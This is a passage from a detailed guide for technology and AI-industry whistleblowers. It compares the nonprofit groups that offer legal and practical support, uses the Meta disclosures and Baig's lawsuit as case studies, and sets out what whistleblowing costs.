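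Some whistleblowers reach these groups through a journalist or lawyer instead. The Signals Network's *EPIC Support to Whistleblowers* (2023) reports that 26 referrals from journalists and lawyers led to support in a single year, when the group supported 41 people in all. The Government Accountability Project accepts applications from journalists, lawyers and nonprofit staff working with a whistleblower.

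The Government Accountability Project's own application is by far the longest. Applicants give their name, address, employer, job title and dates of employment. They describe the wrongdoing, whom they told and what the employer did about it. Those who have suffered retaliation name the managers involved and explain why they think it was connected to their report. The group also asks applicants about their goals and whether they could pay a reduced fee. It might not review an incomplete application, and AIWI lists it as having no anonymous intake.

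Some of the questions show what the group's lawyers will look for. For example, applicants from outside government have to say whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers their type of employer. An employee of a private AI developer may have to answer no, and would do better to mention any state law that might apply.

The Government Accountability Project promises not to share the name of anyone who contacts it, with their employer or anyone else, unless they consent. It says it has defeated two subpoenas in federal court that would have forced it to reveal names, one involving the Justice Department in 1987 and the other the supermarket chain Food Lion. Someone who is not ready to give their name even to a lawyer may do better to start elsewhere.

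### Why most groups refuse documents at first

Psst and The Signals Network tell people not to include documents in their first message. The Government Accountability Project, citing security, does not accept documents with an application. If its lawyers need a file, they arrange a safe way to send it. The group may destroy unsolicited material and takes no responsibility for returning it.

Attaching a file also carries a legal risk. The person has copied and sent it before any lawyer has considered whether doing so breaks a contract or a law, and cannot undo this if the group refuses the case. A description of the file is usually enough for a lawyer to decide whether to talk.

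Classified information is a more serious problem, because sending it to someone without clearance can be a crime. The Government Accountability Project tells applicants to say if a case involves classified information, but not to reveal any of it. Psst and LASST do not want it in a first message either. Federal News Network reported that when Whistleblower Aid was new, Tye insisted it was not a place to send such material. An insider whose case depends on classified information would do better with WHISPeR.

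### How the Psst Safe works

Psst's Safe is useful to someone who wants to record a concern but is not ready to act alone. Before writing anything, the person chooses what Psst may do with the deposit. They can ask to speak to a lawyer now, or ask Psst to contact them only if somebody else reports something similar. Psst also offers a date-stamped record that the person shares with nobody. However, *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, a Global Investigative Journalism Network article about Psst's first year, reported that this option was not yet working, so anyone who wants to rely on it should check with Psst first.

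If the person asks for a lawyer, the deposit goes straight to Psst's legal team, even if nobody else has raised the same concern. Psst aims to reply within three business days, according to its *Safe*. The first person to read the deposit may be a legal fellow, a law graduate who spends a year with the group, because Psst's *About Us* lists handling initial requests among the fellows' duties.

If the person chooses to wait, they can label the deposit with the organisation, department and type of concern. Psst's lawyers compare the labels by hand. When two deposits seem to match, a lawyer decrypts both to check, then contacts each person separately to discuss their legal options. Neither learns who the other is or what the other wrote unless they agree.

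Psst elsewhere describes a different order, in which the depositor chooses whether to have a matching deposit decrypted. People should assume that a lawyer will read it first, since they consent to that process when they use the Safe. A lawyer may also open two deposits and find that they concern different problems, so a deposit can be read even if it never gets a match.

Only Psst's legal team can decrypt a deposit, according to AIWI's *Psst.org*, so the person waiting for a match has to trust the lawyers not to look early. TIME noted at the launch in January 2025 that an opponent could sue Psst to try to obtain the key. Privilege should help Psst resist, but it would not stop a hacker or a government that ignored the law. The Safe runs in a web browser, which makes it slightly more vulnerable than Signal, so later conversations move to an encrypted app.

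Suppose the risk assessor from the earlier example deposits a concern about the company's biological weapons test and chooses to wait. Six weeks later, the engineer in the same building deposits one about the same model. A lawyer notices that the company and type of concern match, opens both deposits, and calls both people. SB 53 protects the assessor for reporting the danger to the state attorney general, but may not protect the engineer. The lawyer could suggest that the assessor make the report and tell the attorney general which computing records to ask for, without naming the engineer. A lawyer who had heard from only one of them could not have suggested this.

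People who match do not have to do anything. If they decide to go ahead, they can approach a journalist, a member of Congress or a regulator together (Jones, 2025, *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*). Psst can also introduce them to a reporter, and it chooses one who specialises in the subject or sometimes one who is already investigating it, according to CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025).

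If no match comes, the deposit stays in the Safe and the person hears nothing. Psst gives no date for deleting the deposit or contacting the person anyway. The person can change their mind and ask for a lawyer. Legal deadlines keep running while they wait, and regulators don't learn about the problem from an unread deposit. Waiting makes sense for someone with a small piece of a larger problem, but not for the assessor if the company plans to release the model next week.

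Matches have probably been rare. GIJN reported that Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including deposits from 55 people in a test version of the Safe. Gibson said that most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, and she knew of at least one match. Few matches are to be expected when so few deposits are spread across the technology industry and government, because two colleagues must both hear of Psst, decide to use it, and label their concerns in a similar way. Gibson hoped for a couple of hundred requests by the end of the second year and wanted more people to use the matching feature.

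### Plans for automatic matching

Psst wants to stop relying on its lawyers to find matches. In August 2025, Jones described an algorithm in development, and Psst still lists automatic pattern recognition as a feature of future versions. It has also advertised for an engineer to build the next version of the Safe.

Nora Trapp has described prototypes that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab made with Psst. In one, the depositor's own device encrypts the report and splits it into fragments, which go to servers run by different organisations. No server can read its fragment. When enough reports arrive about the same company and subject, the servers send their fragments to Psst's lawyers, who combine and decrypt them. Until then, even the lawyers cannot read a report. The system can still work if one server fails or does not follow the protocol.

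Another prototype does the matching inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner cannot inspect. Psst asks for experience with this technology in its job advertisement. Using it would mean trusting the chip's manufacturer, and Trapp notes that some manufacturers' chips have had security flaws.

With automatic matching, someone who does not work at a company could submit a false report to trigger a match, a problem that lawyers can currently deal with themselves. So the lab designed ways for people to prove where they work without giving their names. One checks that they are connected to the company's network while disguising the visit as traffic to an ordinary website. Another proves that a site such as LinkedIn has verified their work email address. In a third, the person sends a computer-generated grocery list from their work account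 to their personal one, and software checks the signature that the company's mail server added.

The network check does not work well for small companies, which often have no recognisable block of internet addresses. Both the network check and the grocery list also require people to use an employer's systems, which Psst currently tells them to avoid. The disguise might well fool an employer, but an AI developer with a good security team would be hard to fool. Psst would need to explain the risk clearly before asking frightened employees to try it.

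### What the groups look for in a case

Every group looks for concerns that matter to people beyond the person reporting them. The Government Accountability Project looks for widespread problems or cases that could set a legal precedent and help later whistleblowers. The Signals Network considers anyone who has disclosed, or is thinking of disclosing, a threat or harm to the public interest that they learned about through work. Its *Impact Report 2025* (2026) describes its clients more narrowly, as people who have contributed to published reports of serious wrongdoing. Someone who wants to report quietly to a regulator may want to ask whether that would affect their eligibility.

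The groups say less about how much evidence a person needs. The Government Accountability Project uses the reasonable-belief test common in whistleblower law and asks applicants why they believe the misconduct happened. Psst is more open to people with incomplete information. An engineer who has seen one worrying line of code could leave it in the Safe in case a colleague knows what it does. At another group, the same engineer might first need to find out more, and searching through files outside their normal work could expose them.

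According to AIWI, LASST will not support anyone who obtained information illegally, such as by hacking or by tricking a colleague into handing it over. The rule is harder to apply to an employee who was allowed to read a file but not to take a copy home. A person in that position may want to ask LASST before sending anything. Psst and The Signals Network also say they do not support or encourage illegal activity, but they give no examples.

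Location matters less for a first conversation than for a lawsuit. AIWI lists Psst's jurisdictions as the United States and the United Kingdom, but in a separate profile of Psst's financial support, it lists technology industry workers worldwide as eligible. The contractor in Kenya could therefore try Psst as well as The Signals Network, although either might have to find a Kenyan lawyer.

A group can turn down a strong case because it is too busy. The Government Accountability Project tells people that a refusal does not mean their case lacks merit. Whistleblower Aid says that whether it takes a case is entirely at its own discretion.

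### When the conduct is harmful but legal

The groups differ most over conduct that is dangerous but legal, which many AI insiders are likely to face. Psst takes such cases. The Signals Network's definition of a whistleblower does not mention law-breaking. LASST supports good-faith whistleblowing about the safety of AI systems and focuses on the whistleblower's legal costs, so it could help an insider facing a lawsuit over a non-disclosure agreement even if the company did nothing illegal.

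AIWI lists cases with no legal dimension as out of scope for the Government Accountability Project. The Project's own criteria are broader, covering violations of law and also a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which a legal product can pose. The two descriptions are compatible if "legal dimension" includes the whistleblower's own rights. For example, section 740 of the New York Labor Law uses almost the same words to describe the dangers that employees are protected for reporting, so a New York engineer who reported one would have a legal case to discuss even if the employer had broken no law.

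AIWI's profile of Whistleblower Aid is unclear about whether the group takes cases without law-breaking. It lists cases with "no clear law-breaking" but significant public interest as ones the group takes, and lists cases with no suspected law-breaking as out of scope. AIWI may mean that the person must suspect a violation but need not be sure of one. Whistleblower Aid asks for a claim of "waste, fraud, abuse or illegality", and "abuse" could cover some legal conduct. An insider should ask the group directly before spending time on a detailed account.

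### Three concerns compared

Three employees of a US AI developer have different complaints. Amira knows that the company told investors outside experts test every model for safety, but released the last two models without such tests. Ben's managers skipped a test that the company usually runs but has never promised to run. No law requires the test. Carla thinks the company owes her a bonus.

| | Amira: misleading safety claim | Ben: skipped voluntary test | Carla: unpaid bonus |
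|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Aid | Fits | Unclear | Does not fit |
| Government Accountability Project | Fits | Only with a specific danger or other legal dimension | Does not fit |
| The Signals Network | Fits | Fits if the public could be at risk | Does not fit |
| Psst | Fits | Fits | Does not fit, but may refer |
| LASST | Fits | Probably fits | Does not fit |

Amira's case is the easiest to place because it involves both a possible securities violation and public safety. If the company had instead misled investors about its revenue, her case would no longer fit LASST, which helps only with AI safety, but the other four might still be interested. She should say how she knows what the company told investors, since an engineer may have heard about it only second-hand.

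Ben's case depends on details he may not think to mention. He should check the company's published safety framework. If the framework promises the test, skipping it may be illegal under California's SB 53, and his case would then resemble Amira's. He should also explain what the test is for. If earlier versions of the model gave dangerous answers about pathogens and the skipped test would have shown whether the problem remained, he has a specific danger to report. If the test measured how politely the model declines requests, even Psst might see little public interest.

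If Carla's dispute is only about a withheld bonus, she needs an employment lawyer. The Government Accountability Project excludes small-scale issues with no broad public interest, and Psst refers people with individual labour disputes to specialists. But if the company withheld the bonus after Carla reported a safety problem, that could be retaliation, and her case might interest all five groups. She should put the report, the bonus decision and their dates at the top of her message so that a busy lawyer is less likely to mistake it for an ordinary pay dispute.

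### How many people get help

None of the five groups appears to have published an acceptance rate. The Signals Network comes closest, because it publishes the number of requests it receives and the number of people it supports. Its figures for 2023 and 2024 come from its *289% increase in 2025!* (2025), and those for 2025 come from its annual report.

| | Requests | People supported | Supported as a share of requests |
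|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 102 | 45 | 44% |
| 2024 | 151 | 40 | 26% |
| 2025 | 556 | 79 | 14% |

The share fell because requests grew much faster than the group's capacity. It supported nearly twice as many people in 2025 as in 2024, but almost four times as many asked. The share was lower in the second half of 2025. The group received 249 requests and supported 56 people by the end of June, then received another 307 requests and supported only 23 more people, or about 7%. Some of the lawyers' time in those months probably went to people they had already taken on.

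These percentages are only a rough guide to an AI insider's chances. The Signals Network does not say how many requests came from AI companies, or how many were duplicates or had nothing to do with whistleblowing. "Supported" also covers very different kinds of help, from a safe house to a referral to a therapist. Of the 79 people it supported in 2025, 78 remained anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge which kinds of cases it preferred. The exception was a former commander in a California sheriff's office.

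Demand kept growing in 2026. The group received 220 requests in the first three months and could not help everyone (The Signals Network, *This is a wake up call*, 2026). By about the middle of the year, the total had passed 350 (The Signals Network, *Awareness & More People Speaking Up*, 2026). Rastello found signs of the same trend at partner organisations and at official whistleblower bodies in the Netherlands and Slovakia (*Why requests from would-be whistleblowers are surging*, 2026). Someone turned away by one group may therefore find that the next is busy too.

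The Government Accountability Project says it receives hundreds of requests a year but does not say how many it accepts. Psst has not said how many of its first 100 or so requests led to representation.

### After a refusal

Several groups try to refer people they cannot help to someone who can. The Government Accountability Project often refers people to other nonprofits through the Whistleblower International Network, which it co-founded. For discrimination cases, it points people to a directory run by the National Employment Lawyers Association. Psst may suggest an employment lawyer where the person lives or a better-suited support group. LASST finds people lawyers and can also direct them to others for non-legal support.

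A group can also refer someone it is already helping. Psst advised Baig, the WhatsApp whistleblower, on his disclosure and formed an attorney-client relationship with him. It then helped him find an employment lawyer to bring his lawsuit against Meta at no cost to him, according to GIJN. An AI insider could similarly go to Psst for advice about a disclosure and to a California employment lawyer for a claim over a lost job.

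Hiring a lawyer changes how a whistleblower approaches the other groups. The Government Accountability Project will not review an application from someone who already has a lawyer in the matter unless that lawyer agrees by email. LASST asks that the lawyer make contact instead. Someone who plans to try several groups is therefore better off sending each a short first message before signing a retainer with any of them. They may also need to keep their own account somewhere safe, because Whistleblower Aid deletes its copy within a month of refusing a case.

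## How lawyers prepare and defend a disclosure, shown in social media cases

After signing a retainer, a whistleblower may need two kinds of lawyer. Disclosure counsel check the evidence, choose who should receive it, write the formal statement and deal with investigators. Employment counsel work to protect the client's job, and negotiate or sue if the employer retaliates. In two recent disputes with Meta, a nonprofit served as disclosure counsel and a law firm as employment counsel.

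The larger dispute began on 14 May 2025, when six current and former Meta researchers sent Congress a disclosure accusing the company of suppressing research into harm to children who used its products, above all its virtual reality (VR) headsets. Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who no longer worked at Meta, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025. Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge still worked there and stayed anonymous, but Meta dismissed both in 2026. Whistleblower Aid represented all six.

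### Earlier cases: Haugen and Zatko

Whistleblower Aid had already combined reports to regulators, press coverage and a Senate hearing for Frances Haugen and Peiter Zatko. Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied internal research and gave it to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal in 2021. She then identified herself publicly and testified. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), the official record of the 2025 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal recalled one finding she made public, that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three girls.

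The Senate later passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but it had not become law by the 2025 hearing. State attorneys general from both parties sued Meta. Whistleblowers who took and shared company documents were crucial to the states' cases, according to Hughes (2026) in *Former Meta employees who shared documents crucial to US AGs' cases*.

Haugen's disclosure may also have made it harder for the next whistleblower to find evidence. Savage testified that Meta began censoring researchers and told them this would keep them out of future leaks. Sattizahn wrote in his answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), that Meta's lawyers edited the results in nearly every report he published after Haugen came forward. Meta denies that its lawyers edit results.

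Zatko testified about Twitter on 13 September 2022. Senator Charles Grassley later summarised his main allegations, which were that Twitter had potentially exposed user data to foreign intelligence agencies and that the FBI had warned it about at least one Chinese government agent on its staff. Twitter disputed Zatko's account. Zatko's lawyers could choose where to send his disclosure, but they could not stop Elon Musk from using it in a separate dispute. Musk, who was trying to back out of buying Twitter, added the allegations to his own legal case, but he completed the purchase that October.

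### Reviewing the evidence

Disclosure lawyers go through the client's evidence claim by claim to learn what the client saw, what the client only inferred, and which documents support each point. They also ask how the client got the documents.

Savage's account of a cancelled project contains both kinds of claim. She testified that she had proposed research into the real ages of children using VR. Meta's chief technology officer approved it with a budget of more than $1 million, and the company then cancelled it without explanation. When a senator asked who could have overruled him, Savage said that, to her knowledge, only Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could have. Whistleblower Aid (2025) went further in a press release, saying the project ended after it reached top leaders including Zuckerberg. Savage's testimony does not establish that Zuckerberg made the decision, though the researchers'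 documents may contain better evidence.

Messages written at the time can be stronger evidence than a witness's memory. At the hearing, Blumenthal read from a Washington Post article about a Meta lawyer who had asked a researcher whether he had directly asked adults if their children used VR headsets. The researcher said he had not, and the lawyer replied, "Okay. That's great." Another time, the lawyer suggested wording a question so that people would not volunteer information about users under 13. The messages establish what the lawyer wrote, though Meta could argue that a lawyer who tries to avoid collecting children's data is following privacy law.

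Having six clients also let the lawyers compare accounts. The researchers had worked on different products, so similar accounts from several of them were harder to dismiss as one manager's mistake or one employee's grudge. But the accounts were not fully independent, because the researchers had been colleagues and some had worked closely together.

### Choosing who receives the disclosure

By 8 September 2025, the researchers had filed their disclosure with Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC enforces the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which generally requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13.

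| Recipient | Allegation it could examine | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Meta hid dangers to children and misled lawmakers | Hold hearings, demand documents and change the law |
| SEC | Meta misled shareholders about child safety | Investigate and seek penalties |
| FTC | Meta ignored children under 13 on its platforms and collected their data | Investigate and seek penalties |

Congress is useful to people reporting conduct that is dangerous but legal, because it can examine that conduct. But a committee cannot fine a company or give anyone their job back. The regulators have more power to punish, but only for violations of the laws they enforce.

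The SEC filing could also help protect DeFriez and Sevedge, who still worked at Meta, because it may bring them under the Dodd-Frank Act. Sarbanes-Oxley also protects reports to Congress, but only on the subjects it lists. A lawyer would therefore want the disclosure to explain both what Meta told investors and what happened to children.

### Drafting and filing the declarations

All six researchers gave sworn declarations, which are written statements made under penalty of perjury, and supported them with thousands of pages of documents. Sattizahn's declaration was at least 141 pages long.

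The disclosure used pseudonyms: Alpha for Sattizahn, Beta for Savage, Charlie for DeFriez and Delta for Sevedge. The exhibit labels used the same names. For example, Charlie_42 was an internal overview of Project Salsa, Meta's plan to lower the minimum age for its VR headsets from 13 to 10.

An anonymous employee's declaration has to be detailed enough for an investigator to believe it but vague enough that the employer cannot recognise the author. A statement such as "A Meta employee says the company discouraged research on children" is safe but nearly useless. Adding the employee's team, the name of the study and the date of the lawyer's objection gives an investigator something to check, but these details can also help the employer identify the employee.

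After the filing, DeFriez and Sevedge kept giving information to congressional staff anonymously, including before a hearing planned for June 2026. Sattizahn was writing another declaration on 25 September 2025, more than two weeks after he testified. Disclosure counsel may therefore need to help a client for a year or more, and each new document adds a risk of accidentally identifying the client.

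### Timing the press coverage

Congress had the disclosure for almost four months before the public heard about it. This gave senators and their staff time to read the documents and meet the researchers. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who chaired the hearing, mentioned both the documents she had reviewed and an earlier meeting.

The Washington Post published its story on 8 September 2025, the day before the hearing. Whistleblower Aid issued its press release the same day, with statements from Blackburn and Blumenthal. Blumenthal's statement refers to "next week's hearing", so he probably wrote it the week before. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted from the release, repeating Sattizahn's remark that Meta tolerated underage children because they "drive engagement".

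Publishing a disclosure just before a hearing makes it harder for senators and the public to ignore, and leaves the company little time to answer in detail before the witnesses speak. But the Post had asked Meta for comment before publishing, as responsible reporters do, and had given the company the original of an internal document. Lawyers for an anonymous source should agree with the reporter on what the company will see, and it is safest to do this before handing over the document.

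### Preparing testimony

Sattizahn and Savage testified under oath. Each had five minutes for an opening statement, followed by questions from ten senators at most. Sattizahn ran out of time, and Blackburn told him to wrap up. A lawyer can help by timing the statement and putting the most important allegations first.

It is harder to prepare a witness for questions that could lead them beyond the evidence. When Blackburn asked about Meta's AI chatbots, Sattizahn first said that he had never worked on that team. Savage said in her opening statement that she could not give the percentage of children who experienced harm in VR, because Meta had not let her do the research. Senator Josh Hawley later asked her for a proportion anyway. She estimated that any child in a social VR space would come across something very inappropriate, and Hawley restated this as every child seeing sexually explicit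 content. Savage agreed, adding that she saw it every time she used the headset. Her experience is evidence that the problem was common, but it does not show that every child saw such content.

Preparing a disclosure well also means anticipating the company's likely reply. A Meta spokesman had said that the company approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in VR. Sattizahn told senators that the whistleblowers had predicted this argument a year earlier, and that the number was meaningless if Meta had manipulated the studies. He later wrote that he and the other five whistleblowers had carried out many of the studies.

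Senators could send the witnesses more questions in writing for a week after the hearing. The witnesses could then look up facts and cite documents, which they could not easily do while speaking. Their answers also created another public record, which the Senate Judiciary Committee posted for download on its hearing page, *Hidden Harms* (2025).

### Meta's replies and the New Mexico verdict

Meta denied the allegations. Its spokeswoman Dani Lever said the researchers had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative, and that Meta had never had a blanket ban on research about children under 13. Sattizahn replied that nobody had alleged a blanket ban. Savage also rejected Lever's description in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025).

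The most specific dispute concerns an interview with a family in Germany. According to Sattizahn, a boy told Meta's researchers that strangers in VR had made sexual advances to his younger brother, who was under 10. Sattizahn says Meta then told the team to delete its notes and recordings. Lever responded to the allegation that Meta erased such evidence by saying that privacy laws require a company to delete data collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent.

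Sattizahn argues that these laws did not apply because the researchers had not interviewed the younger boy or collected information that could identify him. He adds that the boys' mother had consented. However, European privacy law can cover information about an identifiable person even if a relative supplied it, and a recording made in a family's home could contain identifying details. If the mother's consent was valid, Meta's explanation is much weaker. The hearing did not settle the question, but a regulator with access to the consent form and Meta's deletion instructions probably could.

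In March 2026, a jury in New Mexico's broader lawsuit over the safety of Meta's platforms found that the company had misled consumers and endangered children, and awarded the state $375 million. Sattizahn testified, and Meta's lawyers cross-examined him. But the verdict does not establish that Meta deleted the German recordings or retaliated against the researchers.

### How two anonymous researchers became identifiable

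Lawyers for DeFriez and Sevedge wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 1 July 2026 to describe what had happened to their clients. Grassley (2026), who chairs the committee, published the letter with one of his own three weeks later. The lawyers said Meta could have identified Charlie and Delta in several ways.

| Clue | How it could identify someone | Who could have removed or withheld it |
|---|---|---|
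| Job details and past complaints in the declarations | Few employees would match them | The lawyers while drafting, or the committee before publishing |
| A 2023 message sent to DeFriez and quoted in the Post | Meta could look up the recipient | DeFriez and his lawyers before giving it to the press, or the Post |
| Titles of documents given to the committee | Meta could check who had opened those files | The lawyers, or committee staff when questioning Meta |
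| A watermark code on at least one document | The code was unique to one employee | The lawyers, if they knew to look for it |

A company can identify a source more easily by comparing access records for several documents. Suppose one person leaked three files. If 400 employees opened the first, 30 of them also opened the second, and only two of those opened the third, the company has narrowed the source to two people. Labels such as Charlie_42 make this easier by showing which documents came from the same person. Sattizahn's published answers tied that label to the Project Salsa overview and listed two other Charlie exhibits and one from Delta. The lawyers do not claim that Meta used these answers, but an investigator at the company could have started with them.

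The lawyers also allege that Meta could turn on employees' computer cameras remotely to spy on suspected whistleblowers. Their letter cites no evidence that Meta did this to either man.

Their account shows that Meta had the means to identify the two researchers, but not that it did so before dismissing them. In November 2025, Meta formally asked Sattizahn who they were, and a court upheld his objection to answering. Meta's lawyers tried again in February 2026, when they questioned him in the New Mexico case. By then Meta had told DeFriez he was losing his job. Meta may still not have known who Charlie was when it made that decision, or it may have had a strong suspicion and wanted Sattizahn to confirm it under oath.

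### What the lawyers could control

Before filing, lawyers can remove job details, retype a document to leave out a hidden code, or describe a file without handing it over. They can also ask the committee to request a whole category of documents from the company, so that the request does not reveal which ones the committee already has. Each step has a drawback. A retyped message is easier for the company to call a fake, and a broad request makes it easier for the company to leave something out.

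After filing a disclosure with Congress, lawyers can't control whether it is published. According to the lawyers' letter, the committee made the declarations public. A lawyer can ask staff to keep a declaration confidential and can supply a shorter version that is safe to publish. But the Constitution generally protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they publish in a hearing, so a client they exposed would have little remedy against them. It is therefore safest to draft every page given to Congress as if the employer will read it.

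Working as a group created another risk, because Sattizahn knew who the anonymous researchers were and Meta could question him in court. Psst designed its matching system partly to reduce this risk. DeFriez also drew attention to himself when he shared the Post's article on Meta's internal platform. Other employees may well have done the same, but a lawyer would normally warn an anonymous source against this.

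### The dismissals and the division of legal work

Human resources staff quickly deleted DeFriez's post, according to his lawyers. When he complained, his manager told him that the department had been monitoring him for seven months because of his complaints about internal censorship. DeFriez took medical leave when stress worsened a chronic illness. He returned in early January 2026, and his manager told him to do no more work. On 13 January, Meta gave him notice that his job would end on 20 March.

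Meta told DeFriez that it had eliminated his role in a reorganisation. His lawyers say that, to his knowledge, nobody else on his team lost their job. Meta dismissed Sevedge on 20 May, the day he was due to travel for a research project. The lawyers say that Sevedge was the only person on his team to lose his job, and that his supervisor did not know in advance. They also say that both men had consistently received excellent reviews.

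If these facts are right, Meta's explanation looks doubtful, because a reorganisation that removes one well-regarded researcher from each of two teams needs explaining. But the disclosure to Congress may not have caused the monitoring of DeFriez. If his manager told him about the monitoring in September 2025, it had begun around February, three months before the researchers filed. DeFriez might therefore have a claim that Meta punished him for complaining internally, even if he could not prove that the company knew he was Charlie.

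Lawyers from two organizations signed the letter. Andrew Bakaj and Kyle Gardiner of Whistleblower Aid represent the men in their whistleblowing, including their work with congressional investigators. Debra Katz of the law firm Katz Banks Kumin represents them on their employment and dismissal. This lets Whistleblower Aid keep helping Congress while a firm that handles employment disputes prepares any claim against Meta.

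The two sets of lawyers still have to coordinate. A detail that would persuade a senator might contradict a later court filing, and an employer may offer a settlement that requires silence, which conflicts with the purpose of the disclosure. The client should know which lawyer is tracking each deadline. The 180 days for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint usually run from the day the employee learns of the decision. For DeFriez, the deadline would have been 12 July 2026, 11 days after the letter. Writing to a senator does not extend it. Neither the lawyers' letter nor Grassley's mentions a lawsuit or an OSHA complaint by either man.

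### Grassley's letter to Meta

DeFriez and Sevedge had chosen to make their names public by the time Grassley wrote to Zuckerberg and three other Meta executives on 22 July 2026. Grassley asked whether the pair's allegations were accurate, whether Meta had a policy of retaliating against whistleblowers, and whether it had ever dismissed anyone for giving information to Congress. He also asked for records. The letter set a deadline of 5 August, although the copy in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) gives 4 August.

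In the same letter, Grassley asked about comments that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, made in a staff question-and-answer session. According to The Verge, Bosworth said in early 2025 that leaks made the company less likely to change. Grassley also asked about Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta employee who wrote a book about the company and sued it in June 2026. She alleges that Meta sent someone to watch her at a literary festival in Wales. Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026) quotes Katz criticising Meta's use of forced arbitration and non-disclosure agreements.

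Grassley repeated the researchers' allegations without concluding that they were true, and he invited Meta to say if it disagreed. He said Meta had still not fully answered his April 2025 letter about Wynn-Williams. It is unclear whether Meta replied to the new invitation.

At the 2025 hearing, Grassley said he had helped almost 20 government whistleblowers get their jobs back that year. He has less influence over private employers. His committee can demand documents and embarrass Meta publicly, but DeFriez and Sevedge would need a settlement or a successful legal claim to get their jobs back.

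### Attaullah Baig's lawsuit

Attaullah Baig's case against Meta became public on 8 September 2025, the same day as the VR researchers' allegations. Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, sued Meta, Zuckerberg and four current or former WhatsApp managers in federal court in California (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*).

Baig alleges that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data, and that attackers took over the accounts of 100,000 users a day. He says he discovered the problems in 2021 and raised them internally. Meta dismissed him soon after he told Zuckerberg that he had reported them to the SEC. Meta says it dismissed him for poor performance.

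Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* describes Psst's Jennifer Gibson as one of Baig's attorneys. Psst had advised him on his disclosure and helped him find an employment lawyer. The law firm Schonbrun Seplow also represents him. Psst and the firm divide the work in a similar way to Whistleblower Aid and Katz Banks Kumin. However, Baig chose to sue under his own name, so a judge has already assessed part of his case.

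Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the lawsuit on 23 March 2026. She found that Baig had not given enough facts to show that he reported a violation of SEC rules on cybersecurity disclosures, or the elements of securities or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). She also found that his security reports did not concern internal accounting controls, according to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*. Sarbanes-Oxley therefore did not protect the reports as he had described them.

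At this stage, a judge generally assumes that the facts in a complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim, so Beeler did not decide whether WhatsApp's security was poor or why Meta dismissed Baig. The Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) describes Baig's claim as one about possible violations of an FTC order. Sarbanes-Oxley does not list such violations among the subjects on which it protects whistleblowers. Beeler allowed Baig to revise his complaint.

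Lawyers can revise a client's complaint, but not the emails the client sent before hiring them. Baig wrote to Zuckerberg in January 2024, eight months before Psst existed. A lawyer who saw a draft of a message like his might have added a paragraph explaining which statements to investors were false because of the security failures. An engineer at a publicly traded AI company could include a similar explanation in a safety complaint to a manager, provided the connection to investors is real.

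Baig is now on the fourth version of his complaint. Meta has asked the judge to dismiss it permanently, according to the latest report on the case, Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. Meta argues that he has repeated theories the court already rejected and still has not shown that the managers who allegedly retaliated against him knew about the reports he says the law protects.

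DeFriez and Sevedge could face the same argument, and their anonymity would make it harder to answer, because an employer that doesn't know who the whistleblower is lacks the most obvious motive to retaliate. A lawyer can write to the company and name the client as a whistleblower so that it cannot later claim ignorance. But this gives up the client's anonymity, and the letter has to reach the people who will decide whether the client keeps the job. Baig told Meta's chief executive, and the company still disputes what Baig's managers knew.

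## Grants, security, press help and counselling

DeFriez and Sevedge had lawyers when Meta dismissed them, but they still lost their salaries. A whistleblower may also have to pay for medical care, a move to a safer address, or training for a new career. Three of the nonprofits (LASST, The Signals Network and Psst) run defence funds that can pay some of these costs. The Signals Network and Psst also help with security, the press and counselling.

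### What whistleblowing costs

The most detailed figures come from a 2018 survey of 92 people who had left their jobs or changed roles because of a disclosure. Kenny and Fotaki's *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies* put the average total cost to them at £216,987 (about $285,000), including lost earnings. Of the 60 people who gave their income before and after, 40 were earning less and 11 were earning more. Those who had spent time out of work had been without a job for an average of three and a half years.

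Other costs were smaller. On average, people spent about £1,100 a year of their own money on physical health care and about £1,000 on mental health care. Those who retrained paid about £16,000. About 40% of those who estimated their time had spent more than 1,000 hours on their disclosures, or roughly six months of full-time work.

The survey left out people who kept their old roles, so it probably overstates what a typical whistleblower loses. Kenny and Fotaki recruited participants through advocacy groups and personal contacts. Many had worked in public service, and an engineer at an AI company could lose much more salary.

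*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, found smaller losses. It studied up to 1,168 people who had sued companies for defrauding the US government. Their annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 (7% to 9%) lower than that of similar colleagues. In a sample of 89, the average person found a new job in about a year. But the researchers used the median income of each person's neighbourhood, not the person's actual income. Someone who lost half their salary and stayed in the same house would show no loss, so the real difference may be larger.

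### Where the $20,000 to $200,000 estimate comes from

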